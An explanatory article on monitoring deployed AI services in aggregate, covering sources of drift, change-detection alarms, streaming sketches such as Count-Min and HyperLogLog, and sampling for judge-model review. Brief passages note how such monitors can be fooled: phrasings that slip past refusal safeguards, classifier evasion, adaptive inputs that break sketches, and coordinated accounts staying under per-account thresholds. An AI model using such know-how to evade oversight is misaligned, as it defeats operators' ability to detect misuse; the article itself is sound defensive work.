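# Detecting unusual patterns in the aggregate activity of deployed AI systems

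## What aggregate monitoring watches and why it is needed

Aggregate monitoring means tracking a deployed AI system through statistics computed over many conversations. The operator, the organisation that runs the system for users and holds its logs, does this partly because its staff can read only a small fraction of what the system produces. It also does this because some faults can't be seen in any single conversation, such as something harmless happening far too often or many accounts doing the same thing together.

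Aggregate monitoring uses a record of interactions. An interaction may be a message, a whole conversation or an agent run, in which the model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Interactions form a stream when they arrive in time order and are too numerous to store or examine in full.

### What the logs contain

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its *Gen AI* page, which lists the fields for generative AI, gives a fair idea of what a log entry can hold (the project has since moved the definitions to a separate repository). An identifier links the messages of a conversation. Other fields record the name of the model that the application requested, the name of the model that answered, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) going in and coming out, the reason the model stopped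 writing, the arguments and result of each tool call, and any score that an evaluator gave the response. An entry can also hold the full text of the messages, which the page marks as likely to contain sensitive information about users.

Most of these fields are short and easy to add up, but the text, which carries most of the meaning, is long and hard to aggregate. Operators usually also know the account, language and product setting of each interaction. They can use any such attribute to define a slice, a part of the traffic that they can count separately.

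### One conversation and ten million

Reviewers check a single interaction to see whether it broke a rule, but they monitor many interactions together to see how often something happens, whether that frequency has changed since last week, and whether it is the same for everyone. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives an example involving a feature Anthropic had launched that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from a person testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with masses of fake clicks.

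The difference also appears when nobody intends harm. Suppose 20,000 people a day ask an assistant for a mid-priced hotel in Lisbon, and it always names a real, clean, fairly priced one. Before the operator updates the model, no hotel appears in more than 1,000 of the daily answers. Afterward, 12,000 of them name the same hotel. A reviewer would still pass every answer, but the service now steers a good part of the city's hotel trade to one business. The operator can find this out only by counting how often the answers name each hotel.

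In a large service, a change in a rare behaviour is hard to detect without counting across all the traffic. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and an unwanted behaviour normally occurs in 1 in 10,000 of them, or about 1,000 times a day. Reading every conversation, at a minute each, would take more than 20,000 people working eight-hour days. One person reading 200 random conversations a day would see the behaviour about once every 50 days. If it became twice as common, that person would see it about once every 25 days and would have little chance of noticing the change. A count over all the traffic would rise from about 1,000 to about 2,000 a day, while ordinary daily variation is only a few dozen. This assumes that conversations are independent and that some method can detect the behaviour in each one.

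OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, provides a real counterpart to the invented rate with its initial estimate that 0.01% of messages indicate possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI adds that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

### Four sources of change

The count of 1,000 a day is a summary statistic, a number computed from many interactions. Other examples are a rate, a quantile (the value below which a given share of observations falls) and a distance between two distributions. To interpret such a number, the operator needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare new data with. A shift is a change in the distribution that interactions come from, meaning the mix of things people ask and the system does, and how often each occurs. Shifts can start with the model, the users, the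 infrastructure or a group of accounts acting together, and an operator can seldom tell which from the number alone.

Retraining a model can change it in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A single "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward that favoured a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select as a setting. Responses with that setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. The increase was easy to measure once somebody knew which word to count, but by OpenAI's account people were the first to notice a change. Users complained about the model's overfamiliar manner, and a safety researcher who had seen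 "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include the word in their check.

An operator that rents its model from another company also faces the risk that the model will change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 rented model services from 10 providers over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detected a swap that the provider's changelog confirms. Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

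A change in who uses the model can also change a rate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that students account for 10% of conversations in the invented service, and that the unwanted behaviour occurs in 5.5 of every 10,000 of their conversations, against 0.5 in 10,000 for everyone else. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. When term begins and the students' share rises to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 2 in 10,000, although the model behaves as before with each group. A change in the mix of conversations can also lower a rate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and it attributes a drop in goblins from GPT-5.4 Thinking to the loss of that setting's traffic.

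The infrastructure between the user and the model consists of servers, routing, default settings, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions for each conversation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across machines increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted while the fault lasted. Two other bugs overlapped with it. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the damage, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls restricted engineers' access to the conversations that would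 have helped them reproduce the bugs.

Changes to the software around the model caused similar confusion in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes between 4 March and 16 April: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour, and an instruction to write less. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Such problems can therefore be hard to identify from an overall average as well as from a single conversation.

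The remaining source is people who coordinate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One example is a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, which "may seem benign on its own". Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. The attribution to particular laboratories rests on Anthropic's own evidence, some of it corroborated by industry partners, but whoever ran the accounts, comparing activity across them can reveal coordination that a single prompt would not.

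### From interactions to an alarm

One way to measure a shift is to store the distribution of the system's responses and compute how far the current one has moved from it. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes doing this for each condition the operator wants to follow, using either the previous period or the original baseline as the reference. Slow drift can pass unnoticed if the operator only compares each period with the previous one, while a comparison with the original baseline also picks up every intended improvement since launch. Such distances barely change when a rare behaviour becomes more common. Total variation, one of the measures the paper suggests, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the invented service's behaviour becomes twice as frequent and nothing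 else changes, total variation rises from 0 to only 0.0001, so an operator who cares about that behaviour has to measure it separately.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the general form of such a monitor. Each completed interaction becomes a record $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$, where $P_t$ is the prompt with its context, $R_t$ the model's response and $U_t$ any feedback that followed from the user, a tool or the environment. A scoring function turns the record, in the light of what came before it, into a score $S_t$ for some property of interest, such as reliability or safety. The scores in time order form a sequence. From the sequence so far the operator computes a statistic $W_t$, and the alarm sounds at the first moment when the statistic exceeds a threshold $b$:

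$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(S_1, \ldots, S_t) > b\}$$

In the invented service, the scorer could be a judge model, a language model that answers a fixed question about each interaction. It returns 1 if the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 if not. A day's sequence holds 10 million numbers, about 1,000 of them ones. Suppose $W_t$ is the number of ones among the latest 10 million conversations and the threshold $b$ is 1,200. If the behaviour suddenly becomes twice as common, the count rises by about 1,000 over the next day and crosses the threshold after roughly five hours.

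Those five hours are the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm it causes. A lower threshold would shorten the delay, but ordinary variation would cross it more often and cause more false alarms. Every alarm rule involves this tradeoff. The frequency of false alarms is usually measured by the average run length, the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed.

In the simplest mathematical model, the scores follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and another after it. Xie suggests that for language models, a change in the distribution of each score given the past may be more relevant, because users adapt to earlier answers and one interaction shapes the next. Anthropic's routing fault shows why this dependence matters. Its routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and bad answers came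 in runs. Counts of events that come in runs vary more than counts of independent events, so a threshold set by assuming independence will give more false alarms than the operator planned for.

Scores take almost no storage space, and if there are still too many to keep, the operator can keep a sketch, a small data structure that answers a question about the stream approximately and with a known error. The same methods work for refusals, factual errors or complaints. Statisticians have studied alarms on sequences of numbers since the 1950s, so the operator can use existing theory.

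The reduction discards everything the scoring function does not measure. In the Lisbon case, an accuracy score would have marked all 20,000 answers correct before and after the update, so no threshold on it would have raised an alarm. Sumers and colleagues likewise object that classifiers that turn each interaction into a single value make harmful patterns across interactions hard to find, and that designers usually train these classifiers on harms already on a list. An operator can keep more of the content by storing an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Even then, meaning is harder to monitor than volume.

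Xie's paper is a position piece, an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, with no experiments or data. Xie says there is no universal score and leaves open which score suits which property. The scheme has worked on narrow tasks. The hourly checks in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* follow it closely. They used a statistic based on the probabilities that a model gave to a single token, and a change was reported when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also passed a fixed minimum.

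*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied change detectors to the decline of models over long conversations. In one replay, with thresholds set for a 5% chance of false alarm, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes, hardly more than chance would produce. In a separate test on dialogues, the ones meant to provide a stable baseline also deteriorated, and the decline began at the first turn, before any reference period. The detection rates do not carry over to an operator's daily traffic, because the streams tested were far shorter. The baseline problem may well carry over, since a fault present from launch becomes part of the monitor's baseline.

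### How the field stands according to NIST

The most systematic survey of current practice is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although NIST gives the total as over 250.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

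| Category | Question for the operator |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? |
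| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? |

Drift, the departure of a system or its data from what they were before, appears under functionality as a barrier that practitioners have yet to overcome. Attendees asked how to detect that a model had gone stale and whether operators had established performance baselines. They wanted agreement on how much deviation should trigger a review. According to the literature, correct labels for live outputs are often late, costly or missing, so operators cannot be sure whether a change in a score reflects worse answers. Logs can also be a problem, because a system that runs on many machines scatters its records across them.

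Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology "nascent". Attendees said they lacked standards for judging monitoring, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in its results. Another found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, human review and suspending a feature, but gives no rules for choosing between them. The NIST team gathered opinions and findings from published work but did not test any monitoring methods, so its survey is good evidence of where practitioners feel unequipped but doesn't show which methods work.

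## Keeping counts of a stream in limited memory

The monitors that need the least computation count events already recorded in the logs, without processing the text of conversations. Most of these counts can each be stored as a single number. Keeping them for every account and every tool takes far more memory, but an operator can save most of it by accepting a small, known error.

### What an operator can count

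The table lists the usual quantities, two of which depend on other software. A refusal is counted only if a program recognises it as one, and a flag comes from a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "asks about weapons".

| Quantity | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | New users, a script stuck in a loop, an attack | An outage, users leaving |
| Tokens per response | A wordier model, harder questions | An instruction to be brief, answers that break off early |
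| Refusals | A stricter model, more forbidden requests | A weaker safeguard, a phrasing that gets past it |
| Errors | A broken tool, overloaded servers | A repair, a fault in the logging |
| Tool calls | Agents repeating a failed step, new kinds of work | A tool that the model has stopped choosing |
| Classifier flags | More misuse, a more sensitive classifier | Less misuse, evasion, a classifier that no longer runs |
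| Active accounts | Growth, one person opening many accounts | Lost customers, a login fault |

Comparing two quantities often narrows down the possible explanations. If requests rise by 30% and active accounts rise with them, the service is probably growing. If the number of accounts stays the same, accounts are sending more requests on average, which suggests automation. For the same reason, operators usually divide the counts of refusals, errors and flags by the number of requests.

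Breaking a count down by slice helps too, especially with overlapping faults like those in Claude Code, but a finer breakdown means more counters.

### Why exact counts become too large

Suppose the invented service has 2 million active accounts and 40 tools, and its 10 million daily conversations produce 10 million tool calls. The operator wants to count how often each account used each tool in each hour. Each combination of account, tool and hour is a key, the label under which a program keeps a count. There are 1.92 billion possible keys a day, so a 4-byte counter for each would take 7.7 GB.

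Most of those counters would stay at zero, so a program needs to store only the keys that occur. That table has at most 10 million entries and takes up perhaps 300 MB including the keys, which one modern server can hold. But the operator will want other tables (account by error, prompt by account), and each of several hundred servers receives only part of the traffic. The tables also grow with the number of different keys, so they are largest when somebody floods the service with new accounts.

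In *Data Streams*, Muthukrishnan describes the general difficulty as a strain on the capacity to send all the data, compute on it as fast as it arrives, and store it. Sketches reduce the strain on all three. Computer scientists developed them largely for internet traffic and databases, but the same mathematics applies to other events, such as tool calls.

### Count-Min for frequencies

*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the Count-Min sketch, which estimates how often any key has occurred. The sketch is a grid of counters with $w$ columns and $d$ rows, and every counter starts at zero. Each row has its own hash function, a rule that turns any key into a column number in a fixed but random-looking way.

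When an event arrives, the program applies the $d$ hash functions to its key and adds 1 to the chosen counter in each row. To estimate how often a key has occurred, it looks up the same $d$ counters and takes the smallest value. Different keys sometimes share a counter, so each counter holds the key's true count plus any additions from other keys. The smallest value includes the fewest of these additions, so it is the best estimate of the $d$, though it can still be too high. It is never too low.

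The operator chooses an error $\varepsilon$, as a fraction of all events, and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. The grid then needs $w = \lceil e/\varepsilon \rceil$ columns and $d = \lceil \ln(1/\delta) \rceil$ rows, where $e \approx 2.718$ and the brackets mean rounding up. If $a_i$ is the true count of key $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ the estimate and $N$ the number of events, then $\hat{a}_i \ge a_i$ always, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

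$$\hat{a}_i \le a_i + \varepsilon N$$

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds $e$ times its average with probability at most $1/e$. Other keys add at most $N/w \le \varepsilon N/e$ to a given counter on average, so they add more than $\varepsilon N$ with probability at most $1/e$. The estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon N$ only if this happens in all $d$ rows, which has probability at most $e^{-d} \le \delta$.

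For 10 million events, an error of at most 100 means $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, and 99% probability means $\delta = 0.01$. The formulas give 271,829 columns and 5 rows. That makes 1,359,145 counters, or about 5.4 MB at 4 bytes each, however many different keys there are.

An error of 100 is only 0.2% of the count for a key that occurs 50,000 times, but it makes the estimate unreliable for a key that occurs 20 times, which may get any estimate from 20 to 120. The average counter holds 37 events (10 million divided by 271,829), so if the traffic consists of many rare keys, a key that occurs 20 times will typically get an estimate of around 50. Muthukrishnan regards poor estimates of small quantities as a general feature of streaming algorithms.

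Real traffic is usually easier to count than that, because a few keys account for much of it and fill only a few counters. Cormode and Muthukrishnan, in *Summarizing and Mining Skewed Data Streams*, model this with a skew parameter $z$ and find that for $z$ above 1, memory needs to grow only as $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/z}$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

Apache DataSketches is an open-source library that grew out of work at Yahoo. Its page *DataSketches Research Directions* states that an approximate answer is as good as an exact one if its error is smaller than the noise already in the data. If events are independent, a daily count of 50,000 varies by about 224, so an approximation error of 100 hardly matters. The unwanted behaviour in the invented service occurs 1,000 times a day, and that count varies by about 32. An error of 100 would be about three times that variation, so the operator should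 give the behaviour its own exact counter, which takes 4 bytes.

The 99% guarantee applies to each lookup separately, so an operator who looks up a million keys must allow for up to 10,000 estimates outside the bound. The guarantee also assumes that nobody chooses the inputs after seeing earlier answers. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) demonstrates a practical attack that does this to a close relative of Count-Min. The paper also presents a more robust design, which needs memory that grows with the square root of the number of rounds it must withstand.

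### Finding the frequent items

A Count-Min sketch can estimate the count of a key that the operator names, but it doesn't store the keys, so it can't list the most common ones. Cormode and Muthukrishnan solve this by keeping a short list of common keys beside the grid. The operator sets a threshold as a share of all events so far, say 0.1%. When an event arrives, the program updates the grid, looks up the estimate for that event's key, and adds the key to the list if the estimate is above the threshold. The threshold rises as the total grows, so the program also removes the lowest entry whenever its estimate is below the threshold.

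This method never misses a key above the threshold, because its estimates are never too low, but it may include a few keys just below it. With 10 million events, a threshold of 0.1% is 10,000 events, which at most 1,000 keys can reach. With the error set above, the final list should contain no key with fewer than 9,900 events. For that to hold with 99% probability across all 10 million lookups, the grid needs 21 rows instead of 5, or about 23 MB.

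In the Lisbon example, one hotel appeared in 12,000 answers a day. If the operator extracted business names from all the answers and got 10 million a day, that hotel would enter the list on the day of the update. The operator has to look for entries that are new or have risen sharply, because some entries are frequent every day, such as the largest corporate customers in a list of accounts.

Each account in a group can also stay below the threshold while the group's total exceeds it. Cormode and Muthukrishnan describe an extension for keys that form a hierarchy, such as accounts within organisations. It finds every group whose count exceeds the threshold even after subtracting the counts of members that exceed it themselves, so it would list an organisation whose thousand accounts each make only 50 calls. The extension works only if the operator knows which accounts belong together.

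### HyperLogLog for distinct items

Counting active accounts is a different problem, because an account that sends 500 messages must count once. A program that counts them exactly has to remember every account it has seen. *HyperLogLog*, by Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, introduces an algorithm of the same name that estimates the number of distinct accounts from a small set of registers, each holding one small number.

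A hash function turns each account identifier into a string of 32 random-looking bits. Half of such strings begin with 1, a quarter with 01, an eighth with 001, and so on. If the latest position of the first 1 in any string so far is $k$, the stream has probably contained around $2^k$ different accounts. Repeated messages from an account don't change the estimate, because the same account always produces the same string.

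One such observation is very rough, so HyperLogLog makes many. The first few bits of the string select one of $m$ registers. The program finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits, and stores it in the register if it is larger than the value already there. With $M_j$ for the value in register $j$, the estimate is

$$E = \frac{\alpha_m m^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} 2^{-M_j}}$$

where $\alpha_m$, about 0.72 for large $m$, corrects a constant bias. The formula is a form of harmonic mean, which limits the influence of a register that happens to hold an unusually large value.

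With $m$ registers, the standard error is about $1.04/\sqrt{m}$ of the true number. For 2,048 registers, which fit in 1.5 kilobytes, the standard error is 2.3%, and about 95% of estimates should be within 4.6% of the true number. Halving the error takes four times as many registers.

For the invented service's 2 million active accounts, a standard error of 2.3% is 46,000 accounts. If the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in its distillation case all arrived at once, an error of that size would hide them. With 65,536 registers, which take about 41 kilobytes, the standard error falls to roughly 8,000 accounts. The same 24,000 accounts would then stand out from the error, though ordinary growth could still hide them.

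HyperLogLog is inaccurate for very small and very large counts unless the program corrects for it. The uncorrected estimate for an empty set of 2,048 registers is more than 1,400 accounts, so a slice with no traffic would appear busy. When the estimate is below two and a half times the number of registers, Flajolet and colleagues therefore calculate the number of accounts from how many registers are still at zero. For very large counts, the problem is that 32 bits allow only about 4.3 billion different strings, so different items increasingly share a string as their number approaches that limit.

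Counting distinct items can reveal patterns that totals miss. Flajolet and colleagues give the example of computer worms, which open many different connections but may go unnoticed in heavy traffic until someone counts the distinct connections. The equivalent for an AI service is one prompt sent from hundreds of accounts. Searching for such a prompt means counting the distinct accounts that sent each of millions of prompts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Complex Streaming Data Analytics* (Garofalakis, 2025) describes a way to do this by replacing each counter in a Count-Min grid with a small HyperLogLog sketch.

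### Quantile sketches for lengths and latencies

An average can hide problems in response length and latency (the time a user waits). A fault that makes 1 response in 100 take a minute longer adds only 0.6 seconds to the mean. Operators therefore also track quantiles, such as the 99th percentile, which 99% of responses stay below. Computing an exact quantile requires sorting all the values, but a quantile sketch estimates it from a small selection of them.

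Karnin, Lang and Liberty (2016), in *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams*, built the KLL sketch from buffers called compactors. When a compactor is full, the program sorts its values and flips a coin to decide whether to keep those in odd or even positions. It passes the kept values to the next compactor, where each counts as two. Values kept a second time count as four, and so on.

For example, a compactor might hold six responses with lengths of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens. A coin flip decides whether it keeps 100, 300 and 500 or 200, 400 and 600, and each kept value then counts twice. Four of the original lengths are at most 400, and the sketch gives four whichever set it keeps. Three are at most 300, but the sketch gives four if it keeps the first set and two if it keeps the second. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, so they largely cancel over many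 rounds. Karnin and colleagues save more memory by making the early compactors small, because the values there carry little weight.

The rank of a value is the number of items no larger than it. For a stream of $n$ items, KLL guarantees, with probability $1-\delta$, that every estimated rank is within $\varepsilon n$ of the true one. Its memory use is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and need not grow with the stream. *Streaming Quantiles Algorithms with Small Space and Update Time* (2019) roughly doubled KLL's accuracy in practice with four modifications. *The Expiration Streaming Model* (2025) still gives KLL's bound as the best known for this kind of error in streams that only add items.

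KLL's estimates can be far off in the tail. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, its estimate of the 99th percentile may be anything from the 98th percentile to the maximum. If 2% of responses take more than 20 seconds and the slowest takes ten minutes, KLL may return either figure. It could therefore miss a fault that slowed 0.8% of responses, the share of requests that Anthropic's routing bug affected at first, because that share is smaller than the 1% error.

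The t-digest puts its accuracy where operators usually want it. Dunning and Ertl (2019), in *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests*, group neighbouring values into clusters and store only the mean and size of each. New values collect in a buffer. When it fills, the program sorts them together with the existing clusters and merges neighbours as far as a size limit allows. The limit comes from a function such as

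$$k(q) = \frac{c}{2\pi}\sin^{-1}(2q-1)$$

where $q$ is the position in the distribution from 0 to 1 and $c$ sets the approximate number of clusters. A merged cluster may cover at most one unit of $k$. The function is steep near 0 and 1, so clusters there stay small. In an example with 10,000 values and 102 clusters, the lowest cluster held 2 values and the next 10, whereas equal clusters would have held about 100 each. The program estimates a quantile by adding up cluster sizes and interpolating between the means.

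The t-digest has no comparable guarantee. Its clusters can overlap when values arrive in arbitrary order, and Dunning and Ertl acknowledge that this makes rigorous error bounds difficult. In *Theory meets Practice at the Median* (2021), Cormode, Mishra and colleagues constructed inputs that make the t-digest's error almost arbitrarily large. They also found large errors on random draws from some very uneven distributions, whose values ranged from extremely small to extremely large. On ordinary data, the t-digest was still more accurate than ReqSketch, a descendant of KLL that guarantees accuracy in the tail.

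Lengths and latencies are closer to the ordinary case, because models have a maximum output length and requests eventually time out. The fixed range also permits a simpler method, the logarithmic histogram, which Cormode and colleagues note is the best choice when the operator cares about error in the value and the range is known. If each bin is 2% wider than the one before, about 700 exact counters cover every length from 1 to a million tokens, and any quantile estimate is within 2% of the true value.

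### Merging across servers and hours

A large service runs on many machines, and some statistics from separate machines or time periods can't be combined by adding or averaging them. If 300,000 accounts are active in one hour and 300,000 in the next, the total for both hours may be anything from 300,000 to 600,000. Averaging the 99th percentiles of two servers doesn't give the 99th percentile of their combined traffic.

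Sketches avoid this problem if they are mergeable, meaning the operator can combine sketches of separate parts of the data into one as accurate as a single sketch of the whole. To merge two Count-Min sketches, the program adds their grids counter by counter. For HyperLogLog, it keeps the larger value in each pair of registers. Both methods require all servers to use the same hash functions. For KLL, the program joins compactors of the same level and compacts any that are too full. Karnin and colleagues also describe a version that needs less memory, but nobody has shown that it can be merged. T-digests merge well in practice, though nobody has proven a bound on their error.

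Each server can therefore send a few megabytes at most instead of its logs. Sketches can also be merged over time. Apache DataSketches suggests keeping one per hour, which the operator can merge to cover a day, a week or the last 36 hours. Windows of seconds or minutes would require too many sketches, so they need special algorithms that discard old data automatically. The Count-Min error also grows with the merged total, so a bound of 100 becomes 700 over a week of 70 million events.

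Merging sketches also lets the operator answer questions about slices they didn't foresee. With 10 model versions, 50 languages and 24 hours, there are 12,000 combinations a day. A HyperLogLog sketch for each takes 18 MB in total, and the operator can combine them to count, for example, everyone who used either of two versions in Portuguese. A 5.4 MB Count-Min grid for each would take 65 GB. That is far too much when the average combination contains only 833 conversations, so an exact table is the better choice there.

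Count-Min grids can be subtracted as well as added, so subtracting yesterday's grid from today's shows how counts have changed. Some counters then become negative, so the smallest value is no longer a reliable estimate, and the program takes the median of the rows instead. Cormode and Muthukrishnan prove a weaker bound for this estimate. It can be too high or too low, the error limit is three times as large relative to the total amount of change, and the probability of exceeding that limit is at most $\delta^{1/4}$ instead of $\delta$. Keeping that probability at 1% takes 19 rows.

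### Changes of content at constant volume

More memory or a smaller $\varepsilon$ would not help detect a problem that leaves every quantity in the table unchanged. Suppose an update makes the assistant quote last year's tax thresholds to the 50,000 people who ask about them each day. They send as many requests as before and receive answers of the same length at the same speed. The model refuses none of the requests, no tool returns an error, and no classifier has a category for outdated tax advice.

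To catch such a change, the operator has to choose something in the text to use as a key, as OpenAI did with "goblin". Using whole prompts or answers as keys would not group similar texts, because a hash function sends two texts that differ by one letter to unrelated counters. A Count-Min sketch would treat ten thousand paraphrases of the same request as ten thousand different keys, each with a count of one.

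## Sampling conversations for closer reading

A judge model reads the text of a conversation, so it can recognise ten thousand paraphrases as the same request or detect that an answer quotes last year's tax thresholds. This costs far more than counting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, in which a language model checks posts against the company's content rules. The instructions for each rule take up roughly 3,000 tokens. If the operator of the invented service asked a judge one question of that length about each of its 10 million daily conversations, the instructions alone would total 30 billion tokens a day, and a second question would double that. Human review is slower and more expensive. At Pinterest, the model labels about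 100 times as many posts as human reviewers did, at about 5% of the cost per label.

Usually, a judge reads a sample of conversations and people read a smaller one. How the operator should choose the sample depends on whether they want to estimate a rate or find examples.

### Uniform and reservoir sampling

In a uniform sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. This is easy to arrange when the operator knows how many conversations there are, but in a stream the day's total is unknown until the day ends. Reservoir sampling gets around this. To keep a sample of $m$ conversations, a program does the following:

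1. It stores the first $m$ conversations.
2. When conversation number $t$ arrives, with $t > m$, it accepts the conversation with probability $m/t$.
3. If it accepts the conversation, it discards one of the $m$ stored ones at random to make room.

After $t$ conversations, each one is in the reservoir with probability $m/t$. The sampling rule adds the newest conversation with this probability. Each earlier conversation was in the reservoir with probability $m/(t-1)$ before the newest arrived, and if it was there, the newest replaces it with probability $(m/t) \times (1/m) = 1/t$. It is therefore still in the reservoir with probability $\frac{m}{t-1} \times \frac{t-1}{t} = \frac{m}{t}$.

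Another version gives each conversation a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the $m$ conversations with the lowest numbers. It suits a service that runs on many machines, because the operator can pool the reservoirs from all servers and again keep the $m$ lowest.

The operator also has to decide what unit to sample. A uniform sample of conversations contains more conversations from heavy users, so an operator who wants to know what share of people a problem affects should sample accounts instead. Pinterest measures the share of views that went to violating posts, so posts with more views count for more.

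### How many conversations to read

In the invented service, the unwanted behaviour normally occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations therefore contains about 10 cases, or about 20 if the behaviour becomes twice as common. A sample of 10,000 contains about 1 case normally and about 2 after the doubling.

Both counts double, but chance affects the smaller one much more. With 100,000 conversations a day, the operator could raise an alarm at 18 or more cases. Chance alone would trigger it about once in 70 days, and it would have a 70% probability of catching a doubling on the first day. With 10,000 conversations a day, an alarm at 4 or more cases would go off by chance about once in 50 days and would have only a 14% probability of catching a doubling on any given day.

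The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample. The standard error of a count is about its square root, so an estimate from 10 cases has a standard error of about 32%. Reducing that to 10% takes 100 cases, which means reading about a million conversations if one in 10,000 contains a case.

Combining several days helps. Dobi and colleagues compare the average of one week with that of another, and give a planning formula for the smallest relative change that such a comparison detects with 80% probability:

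$$\text{smallest detectable change} \approx 0.76 \times \frac{h}{\theta_0}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the normal rate and $h$ is the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for a single day. For 100,000 conversations a day and a rate of 0.01%, $h$ is about 0.0062 percentage points and the smallest detectable change is 47%. The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, so Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case. For one of Pinterest's policies, they report a detectable change of 5% from only 10,000 labels a day. By the same formula, detecting a 5% change requires about 900 violations in each daily sample, so the figure is of little use for judging how well sampling would detect behaviours as rare as the one in the invented service.

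### Stratified sampling

A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations contains only about 100 in a language that makes up 0.1% of traffic. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the stream into slices and draws a separate uniform sample from each, so it could read 5,000 conversations in that language. To estimate the overall rate of a pattern, the operator multiplies the rate in each slice by that slice's share of traffic and adds up the results.

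Stratifying can also make the overall estimate more precise. In the invented service, students account for 10% of conversations, and the unwanted behaviour is 11 times as common in their conversations as in everyone else's. For a rare behaviour, the best allocation samples each slice in proportion to its share of traffic times the square root of its rate. About 27,000 of the 100,000 sampled conversations should then come from students, instead of 10,000. This sample would contain about 18 cases and be as precise as a uniform sample of 132,000, which is a modest gain given how much the rates differ. The separate rates are probably more useful to the operator, who can use them to tell whether a doubling came from the model or from the start of term.

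Pinterest draws one sample a day for the whole platform and stores the country, product area and other attributes of each sampled post. Its analysts can compute a rate for any segment without a new sample, but a small segment may contain very few violations.

### Sampling with unequal probabilities

An operator can also give each conversation its own chance of selection, higher where the behaviour is more likely, as long as it records those chances. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then corrects for the imbalance. If $S$ is the sample, $\pi_i$ the probability that conversation $i$ enters it, and $y_i$ is 1 if the conversation shows the behaviour and 0 if not, the estimated number of cases in the whole stream is

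$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Dividing the estimated total by the number of conversations gives the rate. A case with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 cases when it is selected. On average over many samples, it contributes $\pi_i \times y_i/\pi_i = y_i$, its true value. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any set of probabilities, provided none is zero.

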